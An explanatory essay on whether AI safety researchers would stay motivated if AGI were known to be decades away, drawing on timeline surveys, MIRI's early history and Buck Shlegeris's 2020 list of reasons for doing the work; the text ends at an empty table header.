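# Would AI safety researchers stay motivated if AGI were known to be decades away?

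## What the question asks and what would count as evidence

AI safety is technical and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, especially the loss of human control over it. Most of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Many people in the field think AGI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They also often say they chose this work partly because they expect AGI soon. If AGI were known to be thirty or fifty years away, some researchers might leave or slow down, and some people who would have joined the field might choose other work. Nobody has tested this directly, and the closest real cases all differ from it in important ways.

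### AGI and its expected date

A person's timeline is their forecast of when AGI will arrive. A full forecast spreads probabilities over many years, but people usually quote only the median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median depends a lot on what the forecaster counts as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a single definition can shift the answers by another 10 to 15 years.

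Much of the difficulty in defining AGI is whether to include physical work. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (February 2026), run by the organisers of a summit on existential risk, defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those jobs include building houses and cutting hair, and one respondent said that their dates would be one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) excludes physical work. Its definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

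At the end of 2026, most people in AI safety seem to expect AGI within about ten years. The 59 summit attendees who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 2033 for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Of these, 73% chose 2035 or earlier, and the latest answer, 2045, was less than twenty years away. Some forecasts have since moved earlier. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Others doubt that progress will be so fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*,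 puts the chance of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks superintelligence (AI that outdoes the best humans at nearly everything) is unlikely by the end of that year. Neither argues that AGI is decades away. In mid-2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was November 2030. Later forecasts come mainly from outside the field. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts gave a median of 2050, and its superforecasters (generalists with strong records) gave 2047. Both medians assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

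"AGI is decades away" can mean different things to a safety researcher. If AGI is delayed only because robots can't yet lay bricks, AI able to do all AI research might exist long before AGI officially does, and nobody in the field would relax. Mowshowitz separates the time until AI has a given ability from the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change what happens. The point of no return is a safety researcher's real deadline, so the question matters only if that is decades away too.

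Even then, some of the work would still be urgent. Of the 59 summit attendees, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, and a government with authoritarian plans might not need AGI to do that.

### Joining, staying and working hard

An outsider can measure motivation in at least three ways: whether people enter the field, whether they stay, and how much effort they make while they are there. Entry is the easiest to measure, by counting applications to training programmes, first jobs and first papers. Retention is usually measured by the attrition rate, the share of people who leave in a year. Effort is the hardest to measure, because hours worked are a poor guide and the effort that matters most in research, such as trying a difficult idea or redoing an experiment whose results looked suspiciously good, leaves little trace.

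One of these measures can fall while another holds steady. Suppose 100 people join the field each year and 10% of those present leave. The field settles at 1,000 people, where departures equal arrivals. If knowing that AGI was decades away halved recruitment and changed nothing else, the field would shrink towards 500 people, even though its current researchers were as motivated as before and would report high morale in interviews.

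A late date could also change what people work on without changing how hard they work. Empirical research in AI safety consists of experiments on existing AI models, with results in weeks or months. Foundational research is theory about how capable agents could be understood or made safe. It is not tied to present models and is slow to produce results. If AGI were thirty years away, an experimenter might reasonably switch to theory, and a funder who counts papers could mistake that switch for a loss of motivation.

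### Which motives depend on the date

People usually have several reasons for working on AI safety. Meindertsma and Ivanov start from this point in *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*. They are well placed to make it, since Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI and Ivanov is a psychotherapist whose clients work on AI safety. The useful question about each reason is whether it is date-dependent, meaning that it weakens as the expected arrival of AGI moves later.

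Fear for oneself is probably the motive that depends most on the date. A 30-year-old who expects AGI in 2030 expects to be in the middle of life when it arrives, perhaps with small children. If it comes in 2076, that person will be 80, though fear for the children fades more slowly. Fear for oneself also seems to follow the news closely. Tadepalli mentions people who posted about feeling physically ill when METR's report came out. Urgency can mean the belief that work must be done soon to count, or the feeling that goes with that belief, and a person can have one without the other. A researcher might calculate that a late AGI deserves just as much work and still feel less motivated to do it.

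Concern for people alive now weakens for the same arithmetical reason. In the discussion under the summit survey, a reader quoted the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that an AI takeover would kill around half of the people now living, and asked over what period. The period matters because most of today's adults will have died of other causes by the 2070s.

Longtermism, the view that effects on people far in the future are a key moral priority now, gives about as much reason to prevent an extinction in 2076 as one in 2030, since nearly the same future is at stake. A later date may change leverage, which is how much good a unit of work does if AGI arrives at a given time. Someone who works in 2026 on the AGI of 2076 has to guess what the machines will be like, and later researchers, who will know, can do much of the job better. But a good early idea has fifty years to spread. So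 a longtermist would still have reason to care about AI risk if AGI were decades away, but might not have reason to work on it this year instead of on, say, pandemics.

Intellectual interest doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, so someone fascinated by what goes on inside a neural network would presumably stay fascinated. A late date would affect pay and careers indirectly, because the donors and companies that fund salaries have their own forecasts and could spend their money elsewhere. But it would also make ordinary career-building sensible again, since a five-year doctorate is an odd choice for someone who expects AI to automate white-collar work in two years.

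Belonging to a community is the hardest motive to predict, because it depends on what everyone else does. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI publication Transformer, AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares the reaction to the suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A group with that reputation may keep its members long after their original reason for joining has weakened, but it could just as easily lose them quickly once a few friends leave.

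### Late for certain, or only probably late

Hardly anyone who expects AGI late is certain of it. Those experts with a median of 2050 also gave a 25% chance to 2039 or earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors and a forecaster known for predicting early dates, is uncertain too. In January 2026 he gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would come after 2195, according to another comment under the summit survey.

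A small chance that AGI will arrive early can matter more to a decision than a large chance that it will arrive late. To use invented numbers, a researcher might give 10% to AGI within ten years and 90% to AGI much later, and think her work would do ten times as much good in the early case because few other people would have had time to help. The early case then adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the expected value of her work, and the late case adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If she learns for certain that AGI will arrive late, her median estimate of the arrival date might move by only a few years, but the expected value of her work falls by nearly half, from 1.9 to 1.

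A researcher who says "I expect AGI around 2060 and I work on safety anyway" hasn't shown that she would carry on if she knew AGI was decades away, because she may be motivated by the 10% chance that it comes sooner.

It is also hard to see how anyone could know that AGI is decades away. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, superforecasters most of all. A researcher who had watched that happen would have reasonable grounds to doubt any expert consensus that AGI will arrive around 2060. Real episodes in which forecasts moved later probably understate how much certainty would affect motivation, because people in those episodes heard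 only that AGI was likely to come later and could keep working for the chance that it wouldn't.

### Why asking researchers is not enough

The obvious method, a questionnaire asking researchers whether they would still do this work if AGI were fifty years off, would suffer from a strong selection effect, meaning that the people who answered would not be typical of those the question is about. A commenter on the summit survey, titotal, pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to find AI safety pressing, and so less likely to become leaders in it. People who worry about present-day AI and don't think AGI is imminent often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

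The figures fit that account. The middle half of the summit's answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Another commenter compared them with a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, where the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120. The commenter thought most of the difference came from who was answering, and that seems right, although full automation is a stricter standard than the summit's AGI and a little over two years of progress separate the surveys.

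It is unclear which way this would bias the answers to the questionnaire. Most current researchers joined when they expected AGI fairly soon, so people whose motivation depends on the date are probably overrepresented, and the field would look less resilient than one recruited under late forecasts. But anyone who already lost motivation as forecasts lengthened has left and won't get the questionnaire, which makes the field look more resilient than it is.

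What researchers say they would do is weak evidence. They can say "I'd stay" without committing to anything, and saying "I'd go" would slightly hurt their standing among colleagues who believe the world is at stake. People also aren't especially good at predicting how they will feel in a situation they have never been in.

Comparing researchers who hold different timelines avoids the hypothetical, but the researchers may also differ in other ways that affect their priorities. Summit attendees with median dates after 2032 leaned towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over, and those with earlier dates leaned towards spending more. Attendees with earlier dates also tended to think existential catastrophe more likely (a weak correlation, −0.25), so the gap in priorities might come from the risk they see and have little to do with the date.

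Better evidence would come from following the same people before and after their forecasts change. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for beliefs, asking 264 experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The second answer was within a point of the first for 74% of them, more than a point higher for 15%, and more than a point lower for 11%. Nobody has run a panel like that on AI safety researchers while also recording where they work, what they work on, and for how many hours. Such a panel would need to be large, because if 11% of its members moved towards later dates, that would be about 29 people out of 264, but only six or seven out of a group the size of the summit's.

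The study would also need a comparison with colleagues whose forecasts did not change over the same months, because funding and public attention tend to shift when forecasts do. The forecasts being studied would have to move later. METR's report led many people to move their dates earlier in November 2026, and a panel running at the time could have recorded whether they worked harder afterwards, but that would not show whether they would slow down if the date moved further away.

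## Working on AI safety when AGI was expected decades away, 2000 to 2020

For its first twenty years AI safety was a very small field, and most people who thought about AGI expected it to take decades. The best-documented group from that time is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It survived years of little money and even less academic respect, and one of its directors estimated that AGI was about fifty years away. MIRI is probably the closest real example of people working on AI safety while believing AGI was far off, but the example is flawed, mainly because the Institute's founder was in a hurry.

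### From speeding up AI to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Institute in July 2000, at age 20, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, they wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption within about three years, and the Institute turned to alignment.

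The Institute began with little money and few staff. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a volunteer coordinator started in 2002, and there was no executive director until 2004. *SIAI* (2011), an outside review of the Institute's tax filings, reports that the Institute at first paid Yudkowsky through research grants and ended 2004 with about $32,000. From 2006 onwards, the investor Peter Thiel and a few other rich donors gave larger sums.

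By February 2011 the Institute had four full-time employees on salaries between $36,000 and $80,000, according to Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who interviewed its staff. Several other people worked for room and board, and some of them also received $1,500 a month. The organisation spent about $500,000 a year. Its theorists were studying how a machine could repeatedly rewrite its own code while keeping the same goal, and other staff were trying to get papers published or recruit supporters.

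The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent $645,000 in 2010, $1.65 million in 2015 and $7.7 million in 2020, according to tax filings compiled in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Pay for executives and other staff totaled about $200,000, $630,000 and $4.1 million in those years. ProPublica's summary of the filings doesn't give the number of employees, but $4.1 million would pay about thirty people $135,000 each.

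### What people expected at the time

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed 2010 as the target date for an AI able to improve itself past human level, though he thought 2005 would be better. (The "Singularity" is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.) He thought 2010 was the probable deadline for beating nanotechnology, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, but not the most likely date for such an AI. In 2001 he still wrote that the Institute would like to finish around 2008.

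So the Institute began with about as much urgency as any AI company has today, and its founding can't count as a decision to work on a distant problem. Yudkowsky later disowned everything he had written up to 2001, and his dates for AI moved later. Around 2013 a colleague recalled his median as about 2035. He had kept working while his horizon lengthened from roughly ten years to more than twenty. That is some evidence that researchers can stay motivated as AGI recedes, but the ten-year figure was a target rather than a forecast, and over the same years he had gone from wanting AI quickly to fearing it.

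Other people expected AGI later. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, collected the early surveys in *AI Timeline Surveys* and reported the first findings of its own 2016 survey of AI researchers in *some survey results*. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, including attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the notes of an online group reading Bostrom's book, gives the combined medians for the groups polled. *2011 Survey Results* reports how readers of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky set up in 2009, answered a similar question.

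| Year | Who answered | Median date for human-level AI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 26 people in technology | 2085 | AI Impacts |
| 2006 | Attendees of an AI anniversary conference | More than 50 years away | AI Impacts |
| 2009 | 21 attendees of a conference on AGI | 2040 | AI Impacts |
| 2011 | 35 attendees of a conference on AGI's impacts | 2050 | AI Impacts |
| 2011 | LessWrong readers (date of the Singularity) | 2080 | *2011 Survey Results* |
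| 2012–13 | AI researchers and conference attendees | 2040 | *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* |
| 2016 | AI researchers | 2057 | AI Impacts |

The questions differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Attendees at the 2006 conference were asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, a demanding standard, and 41% of those who answered said never. MIRI noted that many of them were students. Still, nearly every group put the date at least 28 years ahead, and the earliest dates came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI or answer a poll about it.

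The forecasts also covered a very wide range of dates. In Müller and Bostrom's polls, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. At the 2011 conference on AGI's impacts, the middle half of the dates given for a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080, according to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*. So a late date was only probable then too, and the chance of an early one may have provided much of researchers' motivation.

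The LessWrong figures are the most useful, because the Institute recruited there. The median respondent was 25 years old and expected the Singularity in 2080. One reader worked out that someone of that age could expect to live until about 2061, and so to miss it by nineteen years. Fear for oneself can't have been much of a motive for a person like that, unless they were counting on longer lives. (Some were. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that someone now living would reach the age of 1,000.)

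But the median respondent didn't work at the Institute. In the discussion under the *2011 Survey Results*, a reader combined each person's time on the forum, standing there and reading of its core essays into one measure of commitment. More committed members expected the Singularity sooner and were more likely to pick AI as the greatest existential risk. The same selection effect makes the 2026 summit survey hard to interpret. Although the forum's median forecast was 2080, most of the people who went from it to the Institute may well have expected the Singularity sooner.

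In about 2013, MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, expected AGI in about 2065. This startled a prospective donor who expected it around 2025, and who asked what MIRI would do differently if it believed in the earlier date. Muehlhauser replied that it would have dropped its longer-term investments, including the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a spin-off that taught people to reason better, and research on AI forecasting. It would have tried to convince rich people that AI was near, used their money to hire the best mathematicians it could find, and done almost nothing else.

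Muehlhauser was already working full-time on a problem he thought was half a century away. In his answer, a nearer date would have changed how his organisation allocated its effort, making it narrower and more frantic. Because he expected AGI to come late, the organisation could spend years building a community first.

### What drew people in

In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine, who joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, recalls "a lot of excitement and hope." People hoped to become much saner and more competent, to spread those skills, and eventually to help humanity settle space. Valentine says that fear of AI helped bring people to CFAR's first workshops, but so did excitement and hope.

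This account is one person's memory after fourteen years, and its cheerful picture of 2011 suits the essay's argument that the community has since become too frightened. Records from the time mostly support the account. When Karnofsky asked in February 2011 what the Institute was doing, the staff first described a plan for a panel of experts to sort out the research on subjects such as diet, and then Yudkowsky's two books on rationality. The visiting fellows were working on how to make an AI friendly, and also on why nobody has seen any aliens and what that implies for colonising the stars. The variety of these projects suggests that the Institute probably wasn't in a panic about AI.

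People also found LessWrong in ways that had little to do with when AGI would arrive. Of the 1,090 people in the 2011 survey, 196 had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky was publishing online in instalments. Another 259 had come from blogs and 121 through a friend. Many of the Institute's visiting fellows had first heard of it on LessWrong, according to Timelines Wiki. Someone who came for the fan fiction and stayed for the arguments and the company would have just as much reason to stay if AGI were expected in 2080 instead of 2040.

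Even the urgent plan of 2000 relied partly on this sort of appeal. Yudkowsky expected to attract programmers because every true hacker "wants to code an AI and save the world". Most jobs offer neither, and the wish to do both doesn't obviously depend on when AGI will arrive.

### Reasons for starting fifty years early

Few researchers with long timelines wrote down why they worked on safety anyway. A LessWrong commenter who signed as Jacob, almost certainly the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, did so in reply to a theoretical computer scientist who had written about the arguments for and against safety work. Steinhardt's median estimate for the arrival of AI was about fifty years away, with wide error bars.

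His main reason was that the work would be slow. He thought AI safety involved several difficult conceptual problems, and guessed that they would take between 10 and 30 years to solve. Conceptual research is also hard to divide among many people. A team can run a hundred experiments at once, but if a second idea depends on understanding the first, doubling the team does little to make it come sooner. A society that waited until AGI was ten years away and then hired thousands of researchers might not be able to make up the lost time.

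This alone doesn't quite show that anyone had to start at once. If AGI is 50 years away and the research takes 30, the work can wait for 20 years. The argument also depends on uncertainty about how long each will take. Someone who sees a reasonable chance that AGI will arrive within 30 years, and a reasonable chance that the research will take that long, can't count on having time to wait. So a researcher who learned that AGI was 50 years away would lose part of this reason, but one who learned it was 30 years away would keep nearly all of it.

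Steinhardt's other reasons depended less on the date. Researchers could study smaller versions of many of the problems on existing systems. He also thought AI might jump rapidly from roughly human level to far beyond it (a "fast take-off"), which would leave little time to fix mistakes whenever it happened. And he worried about AI well below human level: job losses, cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons, and shifts of power between governments and companies. He suspected that this worry was unusual among people on the forum who cared about AI safety.

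The theorist on the other side of the exchange accepted these as good reasons, and mentioned being happy to think about interesting problems "even if they don't have immediate impact". Academic theorists have always been motivated largely by that kind of interest. It may be the most durable motive for a field that expects AGI to be decades away, though it does not guarantee that people will choose the problems that matter most for safety.

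Some AI safety researchers still expected AGI to be decades away after 2020. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, one answered that AGI was 52 years away, though the median answer was nine.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Most AI researchers did not work on safety. At a technology conference in March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave what became the standard reason. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

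Ng's comparison to overcrowding on Mars is partly about the date, since nobody has yet set foot there, and partly about whether early work can achieve anything. A person who wanted to prevent overcrowding on Mars in 2015 would not have known where to start. Ng treated the two concerns as one, as people usually do, but they lead to different predictions about motivation. If the date is what matters, a safety researcher who learns that AGI is fifty years away should leave, but if the usefulness of the work matters, the researcher can stay for as long as it goes well. Steinhardt addressed the worry about usefulness by pointing to slow conceptual problems and present-day analogues, and safety researchers had other replies to the claim that distant dangers can wait.

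Karnofsky held back for reasons other than AGI's expected date. He told the Institute in 2011 that he accepted many of its most controversial views, including that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that its work would help. He saw few achievements to show that it had the right people, and he observed that experts who should know more than he did mostly seemed to ignore its arguments.

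In a study of past predictions, Muehlhauser (2016) found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of the field's early hopes. A young academic who took up AGI safety in 2005 would have been working on a topic that colleagues thought distant and that had embarrassed an earlier generation of researchers. It is impossible to say how many people stayed away because AGI seemed distant and how many because of the earlier embarrassment.

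### Why a larger field might not hold

The Institute needed very few people. In the 2011 survey, 180 LessWrong readers named AI as the existential risk they feared most, and a salaried staff of four would equal about 2% of them. If a late date for AGI had put off nine in ten of those readers, the remaining 18 could still have filled all four posts. A field with thousands of jobs would have much more trouble filling them after the same proportional loss.

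The people it found were also unusual. *SIAI* remarked that Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer, and the fellows who worked for room and board gave up even more. An employer can infer something about the motives of people who accept such terms. A laboratory that pays market salaries learns much less about why its staff are there, and would find out only when the forecasts changed.

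Nobody seems to have recorded how many people left the Institute. The recorded departures don't appear to be reactions to when AGI was expected. Michael Vassar, its president, left in 2012 to co-found a medical research company. Michael Anissimov, who ran its media work, left in 2013 when the Institute gave up its annual conference to concentrate on research, and he continued as a volunteer. But there would be no record of a fellow who went home after a summer, decided to leave a problem expected in 2080 to other people, and took a job in finance.

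Donors had to stay motivated too. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the Institute raised in the year before Karnofsky's interview. If he had lost interest, the Institute would have shrunk sharply, regardless of how its staff felt about AGI.

The timing of its growth is another reason for caution. MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that its senior staff expected AGI sooner than before, though they still saw a medium-to-high probability that it would not exist by 2035. This was a mild warning by later standards, but it changed MIRI's work. MIRI began exploring new research directions in private and gave more weight to the possibility that AGI would resemble existing machine learning. Its executive director handed over management duties to do more research. He also forecast less public progress on some of MIRI's foundational research. For example, he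 expected progress on how an agent can trust a smarter successor to fall from 4 in 2016 to 1 in 2017 on a five-point scale, partly because of how researchers were spending their time.

MIRI's expenses then rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020, after growing by only about $1.5 million over the previous seven years. Earlier expected dates for AGI probably didn't cause most of this increase, since cryptocurrency donors and the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI large sums in 2017. Even so, MIRI did not operate at any scale during the years when its staff thought AGI was furthest away.

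Its worst loss of hope came at the end of that growth, in 2020, when MIRI's leaders concluded that the research push they had begun in 2017 had largely failed and doubted that their work would produce results in time. They were discouraged because they thought AGI might arrive before they were ready, so reliable news that it was fifty years away would presumably have encouraged them. A later date could give people who already believe in the problem, but are running out of time to solve it, a reason to carry on.

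MIRI's history makes it unlikely that everyone would leave the field if AGI were known to be decades away, because a few people worked for years under long and uncertain forecasts, at some personal sacrifice. It doesn't settle what everyone else would do. A larger field has to employ many people who, in 2015, would have agreed with Andrew Ng when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

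## What would make one researcher stop: Buck Shlegeris's 2020 list of reasons

Few AI safety researchers have written down what would make them give up the work. Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, did so in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), the edited transcript of a talk he gave that January to Stanford's effective altruism club. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) He lists the five beliefs behind his choice and how sure he was of each. He called them cruxes, meaning beliefs that would change his conclusion if they turned out to be false. One was that AGI would arrive within fifty years.

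### Five beliefs and a fifty-year limit

| Belief | His confidence |
| --- | --- |
| AGI would transform the world if it arrived in a world like today's | 95% |
| AGI could plausibly arrive within 50 years, and before anything else as disruptive | 60% |
| People can do good by thinking ahead about AGI | 70% |
| Developers would use good alignment methods if they had them | 70% |
| His own research was the useful kind | 50% |

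Each figure assumes that the beliefs above it are true, so the chance that all of them are true is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 14%. Shlegeris later added that this was somewhat lower than his actual enthusiasm for the work. One reader was surprised that the 14% was so high. He put the chance that any one person's safety work does good at under 1%, but thought the work worthwhile because so much was at stake.

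Shlegeris introduced the two parts of the second belief with an extreme example. If AI were 500 years away and nanotechnology or whole-brain emulation (running a scanned human brain on a computer) were coming in 20, he said, obviously nobody should work on AI safety. He had in mind any event so disruptive that concrete plans for the time after it make no sense, just as a five-year plan is no use to someone who expects an alien invasion next year. He thought the most likely events of this kind, apart from AGI, were biological risks, followed by nuclear war, a stable dystopia and brain emulation.

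But he would have kept the fifty-year limit even with no rivals. Shlegeris thought the world a century from now would be very hard to influence, even if it were like today's with slightly better phones. Most of the ways he could imagine his research making a difference looked very unlikely to work if AGI was more than fifty years off, because they required him to affect a single event that far ahead. He said that if he learned AGI could not arrive within fifty years, he should "probably really rethink" his life plans.

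This motive depends on when AGI arrives because Shlegeris doubted how much he could influence a later catastrophe, not because he cared less about it. A researcher who followed his rule would still have no reason to leave on learning that AGI was forty years away, even though that counts as "decades away."

Shlegeris was not especially close to the limit in 2020. He gave about 70% to AGI within fifty years. His starting point was a simple rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* years of failure, the chance of failing for another *m* years is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). People had been trying to build AGI for about 60 years, so the chance of another 50 years of failure was 61/111, which leaves 45% for success (Shlegeris said around 40%). When he counted years of work by researchers instead of calendar years, the rule gave a median of ten years or less,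 because the field had grown so much. One reader objected that the rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year, which almost guarantees that AGI will look plausible.

On his figures, learning that AGI was more than fifty years away would matter much more than learning that it was closer. If he learned for certain that AGI would come within fifty years, his second belief would rise from 60% to about 86%, and the 14% would become 20%. If he learned that it would come later, both would fall to zero. Zero is too low, because research that is useful for an AGI 49 years away can't be useless for one 51 years away, and he said only that most of his routes to making a difference would fail.

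### Other researchers' limits

A reader of the talk said she had perhaps never seen anyone admit this. Shlegeris replied that many safety researchers disagreed with him and hoped to make a difference by building a strong research community. He agreed that this was a more plausible way to affect the world fifty years from then.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, was one of them. In the discussion under *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shah wrote that research could also train people who would solve the problem later, give the field credibility with AI developers, and show which systems were risky. His choice therefore depended on the second belief in the list but not on the last three, though he thought an argument about timing alone would change his mind only if it brought the chance of transformative AI within fifty years below about 10%. Matthew Barnett, who was more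 sceptical of early work than Shah or Shlegeris, said that even at 2% he would want perhaps 20 to 30 people on the problem if he controlled effective altruism's resources.

Barnett's answer is about the size of the field. It shows that someone can think AI safety is worth working on even if AGI is decades away, and still expect nearly everyone to leave. Twenty or thirty people is roughly how many MIRI employed in 2020, judging by its payroll.

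Shlegeris's own account of his career suggests that the list only partly explains his choices. He said he mostly relied on the judgement of Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, about which technical research to do. He had chosen MIRI over working for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano partly because his skills suited it, and partly because MIRI had two people he considered far smarter than himself, Yudkowsky and Soares, while the alternative had only Christiano. He also said that when he compared projects, he multiplied the value of those he really enjoyed by two or three. Giving enjoyment that much weight could keep a researcher in place after her work had lost half its expected value, which is about how much the invented researcher described earlier lost when AGI was certain to arrive late.

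"Rethinking" also needn't mean leaving the field. The alternative Shlegeris mentioned in the talk was recruiting and encouraging other people, which Shah's reasons would make more attractive if AGI were far off.

### Adding up the possible dates

Shlegeris's limit and Shah's can both be written as assumptions about one sum:

value of work = sum over arrival dates of (probability of that date × leverage if AGI comes then)

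Shlegeris thinks today's work has almost no leverage if AGI is more than fifty years away. Shah thinks leverage falls much more slowly, because a research community can outlast its founders. Shlegeris gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within fifty years and a 30% chance of arriving later. If leverage is 1 in the early case and 0.1 in the late case, the work is worth 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, and learning that AGI will definitely come later cuts that to 0.1. If leverage in the late case is 0.5, the work is worth 0.85, and the same news cuts it only to 0.5. So two researchers with identical forecasts can react differently to learning that AGI is far off. Whether either should then leave depends on what else they could do with their time.

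Rival events enter the sum by lowering the leverage of late dates. With an invented 1% chance each year of something that makes earlier AI safety plans useless, a plan has a 61% chance of surviving fifty years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. That is why the 500-year example seems so obvious, and why it is a poor guide to a delay of thirty or fifty years. (A reader of the talk also questioned whether a big disruption would really make earlier research worthless, since people can reason about the world that follows it.)

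People in AI safety often argue that their work has the most leverage if AGI comes early, because fewer people will have had time to help and the risk of an AI takeover is greater. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough Forethought research note from January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor reply that this leaves out a lot. If AGI comes later, the field has longer to gather money, people and understanding. They estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and even 10% a year would multiply its resources sixfold by 2045. But governments and other institutions would also have longer to recognize the problem, and might solve more of it without the field's help.

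MacAskill and Taylor also point out that preventing a takeover is worth only as much as the future it saves. They compared three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, both estimated the chances that a world without an AI takeover would also avoid extreme concentration of power, avoid other catastrophes, have people with good enough values in charge, and then reach a very good outcome through reasoning. Multiplying the four chances gives a rough value for the future that a safety researcher would save.

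| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

By these figures the future is worth 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill) if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. The 2045 case scores worse than 2035 mainly because both authors expect authoritarian governments, China's above all, to have more influence by then. (Taylor's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16 and not 0.14, which narrows the gap a little.)

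The numbers are too rough to rely on. The authors call some of them "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have put 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their practical conclusions are more cautious than their title. They still think people who can work directly on preventing takeover have the most leverage if AGI comes soon. They think donors should look more towards 2035, and people trying to improve what happens after a takeover is avoided should tentatively focus on dates like 2045.

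By this reasoning, technical researchers, whom the question of motivation usually concerns, lose the most when early dates are excluded. However, the note's latest date is only 19 years away. If AGI were fifty years off, the field would have time to grow many times over or to collapse, and the note gives no estimate of leverage that far out.

### Fear of dying young

Shlegeris's list leaves out his own survival. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022), by a pseudonymous AI safety worker, argued that it was reasonable to see the problem as a personal danger. The post combined a well-known forecast of AGI's arrival with a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe once AGI exists. For a 23-year-old man in Britain, this gave a 3.7% chance of dying from AI in the next 30 years, against 5.3% from everything else. If he died in that time, there would be a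 41% chance that AI was the cause.

A reader pointed out that the 7.9% came from a report that counted the permanent disempowerment of humanity as a catastrophe, so not all of it represents deaths. But the post's author thought the figure was too low and guessed 25%.

The table shows how much this motive depends on when AGI arrives. It assumes that AGI brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, whatever the date, and applies this to someone who is 30 now, using round figures for survival in a rich country. The 10% is within the range of views in the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team working on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

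| AGI arrives in | Age then | Chance of being alive | Years left if alive | Expected years lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
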